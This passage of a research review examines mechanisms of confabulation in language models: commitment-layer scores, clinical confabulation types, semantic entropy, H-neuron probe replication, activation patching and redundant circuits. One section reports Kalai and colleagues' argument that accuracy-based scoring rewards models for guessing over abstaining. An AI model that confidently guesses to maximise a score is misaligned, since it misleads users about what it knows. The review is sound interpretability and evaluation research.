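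Their method combines several interpretability techniques into a network of concepts for each layer, with a strength for every link. They summarise it in one number:

DSS = (total strength of the correct contextual pathways) / (total strength of all active pathways)

If the links from "concert" to the instrument had a strength of 3 and those from "bass" to the fish had a strength of 1, the DSS would be 0.75. If later layers reversed these strengths, the DSS would fall to 0.25. The commitment layer is where the correct pathway's score has collapsed and the wrong pathway has become stable. In the data, average DSS and the hallucination rate had a correlation of −0.863.

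This correlation is strong but not very informative. The researcher has to know the right answer to decide which pathways are correct, and the strengths of the links are supposed to determine the output probabilities. A low score therefore means little more than that the model favours a wrong answer, so a model with many low scores will often be wrong.

Bhatia and colleagues also don't test their claim of irreversibility. They locate the commitment layer only from the pattern of scores, which shows where the wrong answer takes the lead. To show that the answer is irreversible from that layer on, they would need interventions that succeed before it and fail after it. In their example from Qwen 3, the commitment layer is layer 28. They don't give the model's size, but the Qwen 3 model in their benchmark, Qwen3-0.6B, has 28 layers. If the example uses that model, the commitment layer is the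 last layer, where any answer becomes irreversible because the computation ends.

They acknowledge that they have not causally isolated the two pathways and present them as a hypothesis to test. Most of their examples involve ambiguous words that lead the model to misread a sentence. In one case closer to confabulation, the model answered with Elon Musk when asked about Elon Ganor, a little-known technology entrepreneur. That looks like one of Cheang and colleagues' associated errors, and a strong association could explain it without any layer of no return.

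### Whether different causes meet in one late decision

A defender of a single mechanism can accept most of these distinctions and reply that they concern what happens before the mechanism acts. A missing fact, a wrong selection and an ignored document may all lead to the same late choice between answering and abstaining, such as the one that Nguyen and colleagues measured as a margin. The decision to answer would then be the final cause of every confabulation.

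The evidence gives this reply some support. Yu and colleagues found that late attention failed to favour the true answer in both of their types of error, although a failure to enrich the name would cause this by itself. Both types therefore converge where the model selects an answer, but their models could not abstain, so the finding is not evidence about how a model decides to abstain. In the web agent, the single steering direction worked on errors that may have had different sources in the prompt. But the agent had no missing fact to admit to, and a successful correction led it to take a valid action rather than abstain.

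Cheang and colleagues' training experiment is harder to reconcile with the reply. After being trained to abstain on unassociated errors, Llama abstained on associated ones no more often than on questions it had previously answered correctly. If all errors passed through one decision that responded to the same signal, Llama should have abstained on both kinds. All errors may still pass through one decision, but the signal that should trigger abstention seems to reach it only for some of them.

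For a direct test, researchers could sort one model's errors into those caused by ignorance, those made despite knowledge and those that contradict a document. They could then apply Nguyen and colleagues' search for the components that control abstention to each group separately. If the search found the same components each time, and amplifying those found in one group produced abstentions in the others, the case for a common late decision would be strong. Errors despite knowledge would still be only partly explained, because a choice between answering and abstaining can't account for why a model that could have given the right answer gave a wrong one.

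## The case for diagnosing behaviour first

To separate ignorance from error despite knowledge, Simhi and colleagues first sorted answers by behaviour and then trained a classifier on the activations. Some researchers think work on confabulation should generally follow this order. A mechanism explains a behaviour, so a researcher who describes the behaviour loosely can't say what a circuit or direction explains. Accuracy is a very loose description because it counts an abstention and a fabrication as the same failure. On this view, researchers should first sort failures by observable signs, such as how elaborate an answer is or whether it changes when they repeat the question, and then look for the cause of each kind.

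Suppose two models each have an accuracy of 20% on 100 questions. The first gets the other 80 wrong, while the second gets 10 wrong and abstains on 70. A probe trained to distinguish correct replies from the rest would mostly learn to recognise wrong answers in the first model and abstentions in the second. A researcher who compared the two probes might conclude that the models represent truth differently.

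Real models differ in this way too. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. The older one, o4-mini, answers almost every question and gets more than three-quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains, but its accuracy is slightly lower.

Deciding which signs to sort by is harder. Sorting helps the search for mechanisms only if answers that look alike also have similar causes. Clinicians have faced this problem with patients for over a century, and their experience is the main precedent for the behaviour-first view.

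### Provoked and spontaneous confabulation

In 1901 Bonhoeffer distinguished confabulations that cover a gap in memory from fantastic ones that go well beyond any gap. Michael Kopelman revised these terms in 1987, and many clinicians still use his. His term "provoked confabulation" means a false memory given in reply to a question or a memory test. *Confabulation: A Bridge Between Neurology and Psychiatry?*, a review in *Psychiatric Times*, explains that Kopelman found these similar to the errors of healthy people recalling something after a long delay. Provoked confabulations may therefore be what ordinary recall produces when a memory is weak. This is close to the view that a language model's fabrications are ordinary answers given when the model lacks the fact.

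Spontaneous confabulations occur without prompting. Kopelman (2023), in *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome*, describes a 61-year-old man who said his brother had emigrated, although the brother visited him every week. The man also said he had recently married a local girl, which had been true in the distant past. Kopelman attributes the persistence of these stories to shrinkage of the man's frontal lobes.

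In *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations*, Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod (1996) studied 16 patients with severe amnesia to test whether the two types have different causes. Earlier studies had often defined spontaneous confabulations as the elaborate or severe ones. Schnider and colleagues considered this arbitrary, since a story can be elaborate whether or not a question prompted it. They classed a patient as a spontaneous confabulator only if the patient had acted on an invented memory at least once. They measured provoked confabulation by the number of false words a patient produced when recalling a list.

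The two measures did not always agree. The most severe spontaneous confabulator, a 58-year-old woman, produced no false words, but she packed her suitcase to go and feed her little boy, although all her children were adults. Another woman produced 37 false words but never confabulated in conversation.

Schnider and colleagues then looked for a cause. Patients watched a series of pictures and said which ones had already appeared. An hour later they saw a second series, in which different pictures recurred, and were told to count only repeats within that series. Spontaneous confabulators often mistook pictures from the first series for repeats in the second. All those tested did worse on this measure than every other amnesic patient, so they seem to have stored the pictures without a reliable sense of when they had seen them. Provoked confabulations had no such relation to the test, but were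 more common in patients who recalled more of the word list, which suggests that these patients searched their memories harder and produced false words along with true ones.

This is a good precedent, because a clear behavioural criterion led to a difference in mechanism that a vaguer one could have hidden. But the categories did not stay fixed. *Forms of confabulation* (2012) found that momentary confabulations, an older name for roughly the provoked type, may have several causes. It treated confabulations that patients act on as a special case with a distinct mechanism. The *Psychiatric Times* review describes an imaging study that linked provoked confabulation to damage in the inferior medial frontal lobe, much the same region that others associate with the spontaneous type. According to *False Memory in Alzheimer's Disease*, researchers still have no consensus on what causes confabulation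 or how to define and classify it.

The clinical evidence also complicates the idea that confabulation fills a gap in memory. Kim and colleagues associate the term with the absence of the relevant memory, and give a model's training cutoff as one cause. Schnider and colleagues tested the gap-filling idea by asking 15 questions about things that do not exist, such as "Who is Princess Lolita?", a method very close to the unknown-entity tests for language models. Healthy people answered 0.8 of these on average, spontaneous confabulators 3.2 and the other patients 1.1, and the differences were not statistically significant. Only five spontaneous confabulators took this test, so it could easily have missed a real difference. However, some confabulating patients also scored normally on tests of whether they had stored new information, so confabulation doesn't require a missing memory, at least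 in people.

### Clinical types in a language model

*The Character of Confabulation*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, applies Kopelman's division to a language model. It describes spontaneous confabulations as confident, elaborate and internally coherent, and provoked ones as briefer wrong answers to direct questions. Three measures stand in for the clinical signs:

- Token-level entropy, which is low when the model puts most of its probability on one next token, stands for confident delivery.
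- An elaboration ratio stands for the amount of narrative around the answer.
- The gap between the confidence that the model reports and its actual confidence stands for a failure to monitor itself.

The study applied these measures to 200 replies to TriviaQA questions from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that can answer with or without first writing out its reasoning. They sort replies into six categories. On 50 replies that a person had also labelled, the agreement was *κ* = 0.71. This statistic corrects for agreement by chance:

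*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, if the two sets of labels would agree on 25% of replies by chance and actually agree on 78%, *κ* is 0.53/0.75, or about 0.71.

Without reasoning, the model abstained on 69% of the questions and answered 3% correctly. With reasoning, it attempted every question, answered 17% correctly and confabulated on 66% (29% spontaneous and 37% provoked). Someone who looked only at accuracy would see a gain of 14 percentage points and miss that the model had stopped abstaining.

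The study's most useful result is the shift from abstention to confabulation, which doesn't depend on the clinical types. The types themselves are harder to defend. *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* gives the usual clinical definitions, in which a provoked confabulation answers a direct question and a spontaneous one arises without any external stimulus. Every false answer to a TriviaQA question is therefore provoked. The study has in effect divided provoked confabulations by how confident and elaborate they are, the kind of criterion that Schnider and colleagues rejected. Switching reasoning on would also automatically raise the elaboration ratio if that ratio counts the written reasoning.

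The agreement with human labels shows that the measures can sort outputs as a reader would, but not that the categories have different causes. The paper claims only to name a shift that benchmarks do not separate out. Vannacci (2026), in *Borrowing Carefully*, proposes another clinical division, between ordinary and delusional confabulation in language models. The outputs alone do not determine which division is better for finding mechanisms.

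Reasoning does not always make models confabulate more. *TRAPSBench* (2026) tested models that answer questions about videos. It counts any failure to abstain on an unanswerable question as a confabulation. Letting Gemini 2.5 Flash reason before answering improved its recognition of unanswerable questions by 4 to 13 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Giving Gemini 3.1 Pro less room to reason barely changed its overall calibration score, which stayed between 0.197 and 0.199 across settings, but the share of its confabulations that rested on invented visual details rose from 87% to 96%. *TRAPSBench* concludes that the effect of reasoning depends on how developers trained it. The drop from 69% abstention to none is therefore a finding about one small model, though it shows how much a model's behaviour can vary without any change to its weights.

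### How much the answer changes

Semantic entropy is a simpler sign to sort by, because no one has to judge whether an answer is elaborate. Farquhar and colleagues use it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* to detect arbitrary answers. In one of their examples, a model is asked repeatedly what the cancer drug sotorasib targets. It sometimes names KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D.

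*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* summarises the procedure. The researcher samples several answers to one question, and a language-inference model, which judges whether one statement follows from another, groups those that mean the same thing. "Jeunet" and "It was directed by Jeunet" belong together despite the different wording. If *p*(*c*) is the proportion of answers in cluster *c*, then

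semantic entropy = −Σ *p*(*c*) ln *p*(*c*)

where the sum runs over the clusters. Suppose that ten answers to the question about *Three Colors: Blue* name Jeunet five times, another wrong director three times and Kieślowski twice. The entropy is

−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Ten different directors would give ln 10, or about 2.30. Ten answers of "Jeunet" would give 0, and so would ten answers of "Kieślowski".

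The measure therefore detects answers that vary but misses falsehoods the model repeats. Farquhar and colleagues accept this because they attribute consistent errors to other mechanisms, such as false information in the training data or systematic failures of reasoning. They may be right, but semantic entropy can't confirm this because it measures only whether answers vary.

Entropy can also be high when nothing is wrong. If a researcher asks a model ten times for a paper by a prolific scientist, ten different real papers give the same entropy, 2.30, as ten invented ones. Variation does indicate error when a question has only one right answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that a widely used chatbot gave three different titles for the doctoral dissertation of Adam Kalai, one of the company's researchers, and all three were wrong. Because the dissertation has only one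 title, a reader could have known without looking it up that at least two were false.

### Changing the circumstances

When researchers repeat a question, only chance varies. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that researchers need to vary much more than that before they interpret what they find inside a model. They mainly criticise the search for beliefs, desires and intentions. In that search, a researcher lists the features a belief should have, such as being usually true, fitting with other beliefs, covering many topics and guiding what the system does. The researcher then looks for an internal state with those features, often with a probe.

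One of their objections is that most statements labelled true are also believed by experts or sound reasonable, so a probe that separates true from false sentences may have found any of these properties. Marks and Tegmark had a version of this problem with their translations, where the true statements were mostly the probable ones.

Another objection is that the same evidence would fit a state other than belief. The philosopher Michael Bratman distinguished belief from acceptance, which means treating a claim as good enough to act on. Someone who picks a mushroom may treat it as poisonous because a mistake would be dangerous, while believing that it is probably safe. The stakes affect what a person accepts but should not affect what they believe, so an observer can tell the two apart only by changing the stakes and watching what happens. A probe on a fixed list of sentences can't do this.

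Confabulation raises the same question. A model that names Jeunet may represent the answer as true, or it may produce the best available name because it was asked for one. Without access to the activations, researchers can test whether it still gives the name when wrong answers are penalised, and either result would be informative.

Friedman and Duede compare this to neuroscience, where Krakauer and colleagues made a similar argument in 2017. Researchers had studied how weakly electric fish respond to electrical signals covering the whole body. When they watched the fish hunt, they realised that whole-body signals mainly serve communication, while prey produce signals confined to a small area. They then applied localised signals and found a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments would have missed. Studies of confabulation could be making the same mistake, since most use isolated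 short questions. Obeso and colleagues' probes transferred better from long texts to short answers than the other way round, which suggests that long texts contain kinds of error that short answers don't.

For language models, Friedman and Duede suggest varying the training, standing instructions, type of prompt, available tools and earlier conversation. They cite Geng and colleagues (2025), who asked models for their views and observed related choices, such as whether to use disposable cutlery. The models' stated views and choices both shifted after they debated or read about the topic. A direction found with isolated questions might therefore work differently late in a conversation.

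They also ask for severe tests, a term from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A hypothesis passes a severe test only if it would almost certainly have failed had it been false. By this standard, their own example about confabulation is weak. Sui and colleagues, including Duede, found that hallucinated text is more narrative in style than other text. Friedman and Duede conclude that users could give extra scrutiny to unusually narrative answers, a method they call robust and powerful. But this method would miss a two-word answer such as "Konrad Adenauer", and it could wrongly flag a true biography. A severe test would compare true and false texts of the same genre and length. Without that comparison, narrative style could reflect genre or length rather than falsehood, much as a probe can learn to recognise the year in a question.

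### Why training and scoring reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues approach confabulation by asking what training encourages a model to do. Their argument covers both pretraining and how developers evaluate the finished model.

The pretraining part compares writing a valid answer with judging whether a given answer is valid. Any language model can serve as a judge of this kind. Let *V* be the set of valid answers and *E* the set of plausible wrong ones. The judge counts an answer as valid if the model gives it a probability greater than 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues test this judge on a mixture that is half valid answers, drawn from the training distribution, and half random wrong ones. They prove that

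error rate ≥ 2 × (judge's error rate) − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

The last term, *δ*, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model assigns to the answers it classifies as valid and the total probability of those answers in the training distribution.

A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |*V*|/|*E*| is about 0.003, ignoring abstentions. If the judge is wrong 10% of the time and *δ* is zero, the model must produce a wrong date at least 0.2 − 0.003, or 19.7%, of the time. This holds even if the training data contain no errors, because a model that has not learned a person's birthday cannot work it out from the name.

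Kalai and colleagues also show that, in a simplified setting, the hallucination rate should be at least roughly the proportion of facts that appear exactly once in training. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of them wrong. Capital cities appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

The theorem doesn't make confabulation inevitable. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would never state a falsehood, and the formula allows for this because *δ* would then be close to 1. The pressure to confabulate comes from matching the training text closely, which pretraining rewards. Later training could remove much of that pressure, but the model would then match the text less closely.

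According to the second part of the argument, the usual scoring discourages developers from doing so. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and an abstention earn nothing, even a guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average. With a penalty of *L* points for a wrong answer, a guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p* − *L*(1 − *p*). That is better than abstaining only if

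*p* > *L*/(1 + *L*)

so a penalty of 3 makes guessing worthwhile only above 75%. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric.

They tried this on the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple remedy, in which the model writes two answers independently and abstains if it judges them inconsistent. Under ordinary scoring, the remedy reduced errors in all four models but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who cared about the leaderboard would reject it. With open rubrics, the remedy improved the score at every penalty, after it was adapted to pick the better answer when there was no penalty. All the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. Yet at penalties of 3 and 9, without the remedy, all four scored below zero, worse than if they had always abstained.

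These results show that the models adjust to the stakes, though not enough. Friedman and Duede recommend this kind of variation in circumstances, and here it reveals a partial adjustment that a single abstention rate would conceal. But Kalai and colleagues did not retrain any models in this experiment, so it supports the claim that accuracy scores discourage a remedy more directly than it supports the claim that such scores made models confabulate.

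The account also does little to specify what happens inside the network. Training that rewards guessing could produce a recognition circuit that misfires, neurons that promote compliance, or no dedicated parts at all. The account's prediction about rare facts fits Cheang and colleagues' finding that nearly all answers about the least popular subjects were errors that barely depended on the subject's name. It is less helpful in explaining Mistral's answer that the Java Trench is in the Pacific, since Mistral reliably gave the right ocean under another prompt.

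### What the outputs leave out

Behaviour can provide good evidence that a model has a fact, but only weak evidence that it lacks one. If the model gives the right answer under another wording, it probably has the fact, unless the answer was a lucky guess. But no number of wrong answers proves that the fact is missing, since the next wording might retrieve it. An interpretability researcher would therefore be partly right to object that observable signs will never be enough, because a missing fact and an unused one can produce the same words.

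A model that gives the same false answer ten times may have learned a false statement, may be following a strong association of another kind, like the one between Obama and Chicago, or may have stored the right fact but always favour something else. Semantic entropy is zero in all three cases. Cheang and colleagues blocked attention inside the model and could then distinguish answers that depended heavily on the name from those that did not. This doesn't show which of the three explanations is correct, but it provides information that the text of the answers lacks.

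Internal signals can also predict errors that the outputs don't reveal. On long texts, Obeso and colleagues' probe detected fabricated names much better than semantic entropy did. Nguyen and colleagues found that some components carry more information about whether a question is answerable than the model's decision reflects. *TRAPSBench* extends this claim to models that process video, concluding that they encode restraint but don't express it.

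Some researchers have defined confabulation in terms of internal states. Sui and colleagues cite a 2023 account by Liu and colleagues that defines it as a mismatch between the model's confidence in its output and a probe's estimate of whether that output is true. On that definition, nobody could diagnose a confabulation from behaviour alone. But the definition depends on the probe's accuracy, and researchers train and check probes against answers they have already labelled true or false. If those labels mix abstentions with errors, or facts the model didn't know with facts it knew but didn't use, the probe will learn the same mixed categories.

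### Whether the two approaches conflict

The better interpretability studies already classify behaviour before looking for a mechanism. Ardoin and colleagues designed a dataset to isolate fabrication about unknown entities before they extracted a direction. Gao and colleagues chose their questions by how consistently the model answered them. Friedman and Duede say that internal methods are worth pursuing but doubt that these methods provide even the largest part of the answer.

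The remaining disagreement depends largely on the purpose of the diagnosis. A hospital that wants to know which answers to check can use semantic entropy or a stated penalty without knowing why the model errs. Friedman and Duede are right that a behavioural sign may be enough for this purpose, provided it works on the hospital's own questions. Someone who claims to have found the mechanism of confabulation must also intervene inside the model, because several mechanisms could produce the same pattern of answers.

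The two ways of sorting would conflict if they gave different groups. Suppose that suppressing one set of features stopped both the falsehoods that a model repeats and those that change each time. Farquhar and colleagues' division would still be useful for choosing a detector, but their claim that the two have different mechanisms would be in doubt for that model. If the suppression stopped only half of the falsehoods with zero entropy, that category would need dividing. The clinical categories changed in much this way after Schnider and colleagues found a test that set some patients apart, so a behavioural diagnosis is better treated as a first hypothesis than as a fixed classification.

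Researchers could combine the approaches by studying the small DeepSeek model, which stopped abstaining when it reasoned first, although its weights were the same in both conditions. If the questions were also the same, the familiarity of the names can't by itself explain the change. Researchers could look for differences in the activations just before the final answer, then test whether altering them restores abstention. The comparison would be imperfect because, with reasoning on, the model writes a long passage before it answers, and a false statement in that passage may make the wrong answer look well supported.

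## Whether prediction and steering identify a mechanism

Suppose researchers made that comparison and found a direction that predicts when the DeepSeek model will confabulate, and pushing the activations along this direction made the model abstain again. Many of the studies of neurons, circuits and directions would count this as finding at least part of the mechanism. The objection is that many parts of a model could pass both tests, including parts that play no role in confabulation when no one is altering the model's activations.

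With this objection in mind, Cavus and colleagues examined the H-neurons, the few neurons whose activity Gao and colleagues found to predict false answers. Cavus and colleagues repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and its medical counterpart, MedGemma 4B, using 2,000 questions each from TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open. They then applied five diagnostics to find out whether the selected neurons were special.

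### Repeating the search for H-neurons

In the original search, Gao and colleagues trained only on TriviaQA, tuned the penalty strength and kept only neurons with positive weights. In the new search, Cavus and colleagues searched each dataset separately, fixed the penalty in advance and kept every neuron with a non-zero weight, including any whose activity correlates with true answers. They also counted abstentions as wrong answers, whereas Gao and colleagues had excluded them. A question on which the model abstained all ten times would therefore count as a hallucination, so a probe could gain some of its accuracy by recognising abstentions.

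Even so, the prediction result held up. In Gemma, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.81 on TriviaQA with only nine neurons, 0.97 on BioASQ with eight, and 0.63 on NQ-Open with four. The figures for MedGemma were a little lower on every dataset.

Cavus and colleagues say that their probes beat the original ones on TriviaQA and BioASQ, but they compare their own AUROC minus 0.5 with the original probes' gain in accuracy over random neurons. A fairer comparison uses their TriviaQA-trained probe's balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to true and false answers. This was 71% on TriviaQA, 65% on NQ-Open and 78% on BioASQ. The original figures for Gemma were 77%, 71% and 71%.

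### Why the penalty picks arbitrarily

The L1 penalty depends only on the total size of the weights. Suppose neurons A and B always have the same activity, and the probe predicts best when their two weights add up to 2. The weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) all give the same predictions and the same penalty of 2, so nothing in the training favours one over another. In real data, the two neurons would differ slightly. If predictions from A were wrong for two answers in a hundred and predictions from B were wrong for three, A could get all the weight and B none. Only A would then be listed as an H-neuron, although B carries nearly the same information. Another hundred questions could reverse the result.

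An L2 penalty adds up the squares of the weights instead. This gives 4 for (2, 0) and 2 for (1, 1), so the probe divides the weight evenly. Cavus and colleagues cite a 2005 paper by the statisticians Zou and Hastie for the general result that L1 selection chooses arbitrarily within groups of correlated variables. Their diagnostics test whether this happened to the H-neurons:

1. Correlation. For each selected neuron, they looked for the unselected neuron whose contribution rises and falls with it most closely. They consider it a warning sign if more than about 30% of the selected neurons have a correlation above 0.7 with an unselected one.
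2. Resampling. They drew new training sets at random from the original one, so that some answers appeared twice and others not at all, and repeated the search five times. They then measured the Jaccard similarity between the resulting sets of neurons and took a value below 0.7 as a warning.
3. A different penalty. They retrained the probe with an L2 penalty, ranked the neurons by weight, and checked how many of the original selection were still at the top. Less than half is a warning.
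4. Random controls. They switched off the selected neurons, and separately the same number of random neurons from the same layers.
5. Other data and models. They compared the sets that they had found in different datasets and in the two models.

They describe the thresholds as rules of thumb. The table gives the results of the first three diagnostics for Gemma. The TriviaQA column comes from a repeat run that selected ten neurons instead of nine.

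| | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-neurons selected | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| H-neurons with a close correlate | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Mean overlap between resamples | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Share also selected under L2 | 10% | 25% | 0% |

Nineteen of the 22 neurons had a close correlate outside the selection. This shows that the selection is not unique, but Cavus and colleagues do not report how many randomly chosen neurons have such a correlate. The model has 348,160 neurons, so most of them may have one.

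The limited overlap between resamples is a less serious problem than it seems. Two sets of ten neurons with six in common have a Jaccard similarity of 6/14, or 0.43, so the TriviaQA searches must have shared about six of their ten neurons. Random selections would almost never share even one. The search therefore repeatedly selects from a small pool of neurons, although its choice within that pool is arbitrary.

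The disagreement between the L1 and L2 penalties adds little to this, because their lists of top neurons could have very little in common even if one group of interchangeable neurons carried most of the signal. For example, if ten such neurons share a total weight of 4 and an unrelated neuron has a weight of 1, L1 could put all of the shared weight on one of the ten and rank it first. L2 would give each of the ten 0.4 and rank the unrelated neuron first.

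The TriviaQA and BioASQ searches shared four neurons, and the TriviaQA and NQ-Open searches shared one. BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none, so no neuron appeared in all three. Two random sets of ten and eight neurons would share about 0.0002 on average, so an overlap of four is far more than chance would produce. One neuron in layer 16 was in Gemma's sets for TriviaQA and BioASQ and in MedGemma's set for BioASQ, but Cavus and colleagues did not test it on its own.

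Different neurons also seem to carry much the same information. The neurons selected in the NQ-Open and BioASQ searches did not overlap, yet a probe trained on NQ-Open distinguished true from false BioASQ answers with an AUROC of 0.81. Cavus and colleagues conclude that the search finds a sparse sample of a larger correlated structure, and that researchers should judge claims about detection separately from claims about location.

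### Suppressing the neurons lowered accuracy

For the fourth diagnostic, Cavus and colleagues asked 500 questions with five random seeds, first with the model unchanged and then with the neurons switched off or doubled. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| | Gemma 3 4B on TriviaQA | MedGemma 4B on BioASQ |
|---|---|---|
| Model unchanged | 49.6 | 48.6 |
| H-neurons off | 47.2 | 47.7 |
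| H-neurons doubled | 49.0 | 46.7 |
| Random neurons | 48.2 | 50.4 |

Switching the H-neurons off lowered accuracy by 2.4 points in Gemma and 0.9 in MedGemma. Both drops were statistically significant on McNemar's test, which compares how many answers changed from right to wrong with how many changed from wrong to right. Cavus and colleagues conclude that the neurons have a causal effect beyond that of random neurons.

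The figures give this conclusion little support, because the test compares intervening on the H-neurons with no intervention, instead of with intervening on random neurons. In Gemma, the two interventions differ by 1 point, or five questions in 500. In MedGemma, intervening on random neurons changed accuracy by 1.8 points, twice as much as with the H-neurons, but in the opposite direction.

The direction of the change is also a problem for the original theory. If these neurons promote falsehood, switching them off should not reduce the number of correct answers. The set could include neurons with negative weights, whose activity is associated with true answers, and this may partly explain the change. Gao and colleagues excluded such neurons and tuned their penalty partly to preserve correct answers.

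A fall in accuracy could even be compatible with over-compliance. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and the rest wrongly, and suppressing the neurons makes it more willing to abstain, so it now gives 47 correct answers, 40 wrong answers and 13 abstentions. Its accuracy has fallen by 3 percentage points, but it confabulates less often. Cavus and colleagues counted abstentions as wrong, so we can't tell from their figures whether this happened. Such a result would still count against specificity, because the neurons would also be supporting some correct answers.

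Doubling the neurons also lowered accuracy in both models. If a change in either direction lowers accuracy, the intervention may simply be disturbing the model. Cavus and colleagues did not test whether it damaged other abilities, and they call that test the most important follow-up.

### Information a model contains and information it uses

A probe can succeed because of what it learns in its own training. Cavus and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Hewitt and Liang, who found that probes can do well on control tasks with random labels. For example, a researcher could sort film titles into two groups by coin toss, then train a probe to recover the group from the model's activations. The model can't represent a grouping the researcher has just made up, so any success comes from the probe memorising titles. The useful measure is how much better the probe does on the real task than on the control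 task.

A linear probe that takes 348,160 neurons as input and trains on a few thousand answers can fit almost any labelling of those answers, so testing it on answers left out of training matters a great deal. Both teams did this for the H-neurons, which makes memorised names a minor worry. But testing on new questions does not remove shortcuts that they share with the training questions, such as the years in Kazei's questions.

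Interventions test whether the model uses the information, but a successful one only partly answers that question. In Kazei's experiments on Qwen3-1.7B, steering along three very different directions had much the same effect, and so did forcing the first word. The interventions worked, but they did not show which of these, if any, determines whether Qwen abstains in normal use.

Suppose a model abstains whenever *u* + *v* is greater than 1, where *u* and *v* are its activations along two directions. On ordinary questions, *u* ranges from 0 to 2 depending on how unfamiliar the name is, while *v* is always 0 and so has no effect on whether the model abstains. Adding 2 to *v* would still make the model abstain every time, so a researcher who found *v* first could report a direction with perfect control over abstention.

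A better test copies the candidate's activation from one normal run into another. Barez and colleagues describe a measure for this. Let *M*₁ be the value of some output on the first question, *M*₂ its value on the second, and *M*ₚ its value on the first question after the copy. Then

recovery = (*M*ₚ − *M*₁) / (*M*₂ − *M*₁)

Suppose the output is the commit-abstain margin, which is 3 on a question where the model confabulated and −5 on one where it abstained. If copying the candidate from the second run into the first changes the margin to −1, recovery is (−1 − 3)/(−5 − 3) = 0.5, so the candidate accounts for half the difference. In the earlier example, copying *u* would recover everything, while copying *v* would recover nothing because *v* has the same value in both runs. Barez and colleagues warn that the measure becomes erratic when the two runs hardly differ.

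Many of the interventions on the candidate mechanisms for confabulation, including the strongest ones by Gao and colleagues and by Ferrando and colleagues, pushed components beyond the values that occur in normal runs. These interventions show what a component can do to the output, which may be much more than it normally does.

Two kinds of intervention can also give different locations. Meng and colleagues located facts by restoring activations and seeing whether the right answer returned. Hase and colleagues reported in 2023 that locations found this way are a poor guide to which layer a researcher should edit to change a fact. Both results are causal, but restoring activations tests where information passes, while editing tests where a change can override it. Similarly, suppressing a set of features may stop a false answer even if the answer arises elsewhere.

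### Different circuits for the same computation

The problem of arbitrary selection also arises with circuits. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied it in a task where they knew what the model had to compute. Given a sequence such as A B C D … A B C, the model has to continue with D. They divided the vocabulary into four bands, from common tokens to rare ones, and searched for the circuit that performs the copying in each band and in a mixture of tokens sampled by frequency. They ran three searches for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

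The search method, ACDC, goes through the connections between components and removes those that affect the output least. The circuits it found for different frequency bands had different connections, and the circuits for rare tokens were larger. These differences alone do not show that the model copies rare words by a separate mechanism.

When Bayat Makou and colleagues tested each circuit on the other bands, the difference between bands largely disappeared. Connections found only for one band also helped on the others, and in every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most bands achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers could also swap activations between runs on common and rare tokens. Even repeated searches within one band found different circuits with the same function. The researchers call the apparent difference "phantom specialization".

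A control experiment makes this more convincing. It used small transformers trained to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue. One rule was to copy from the prompt, and the other was to ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer. The same procedure detected the difference in six models that demonstrably used different components for the two rules. A smaller test on subject–verb agreement gave results like those for copying. However, the models are small by current standards, and neither task involves recalling facts about the world.

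Earlier work had found the same problem in toy models. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Méloux and colleagues (2025) enumerated every candidate explanation of such models and found that several different circuits could meet the usual criteria, and so could several interpretations of what a circuit computes.

Researchers could test whether confabulation has several mechanisms by searching for a circuit separately in errors a model makes from ignorance and errors it makes despite knowing the answer. Finding different components would not be enough to show that the mechanisms differ. Researchers would also have to check whether the components found for one kind of error work for the other.

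#### How stable the Commit-Abstain Circuit is

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* provides more evidence of stability than most studies of confabulation. Nguyen and colleagues checked three models and found that changing the strength of the penalty or the number of candidates gave circuits with a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.83 to the original. Varying the list of abstaining tokens, from 8 to 36 tokens, hardly changed the circuit's average size, but they do not report whether its components stayed the same.

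These checks are easier to pass than the ones Cavus and colleagues applied to the H-neurons. The ten runs that decided which components to keep used the same questions and the same shortlist, and differed only in the starting values of the gates. Nguyen and colleagues had chosen the shortlist by how differently each component contributed to answerable and unanswerable questions. They pooled the three benchmarks to do this, so it is unclear whether each benchmark alone would lead to the same circuit.

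They also did not run the circuit by itself. They recorded its components' contributions while the rest of the model was running, and the sum of those contributions usually agreed with the full margin. The choice of test can matter a lot. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that their copying circuits looked up to 85 percentage points more accurate when they kept every outgoing connection of the selected components than when they kept only the connections that the search had selected.

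### Whether a redundant mechanism is still a mechanism

Defenders of these candidates can reply that a mechanism does not have to be unique. If neurons A and B both carry a signal that leads to a false answer, the mechanism includes both, and a search that finds only one has still found part of it. Biologists use the term "degeneracy" when different structures perform the same function, and Bayat Makou and colleagues apply it to circuits. In their title, they refer to the many circuits for copying as one mechanism.

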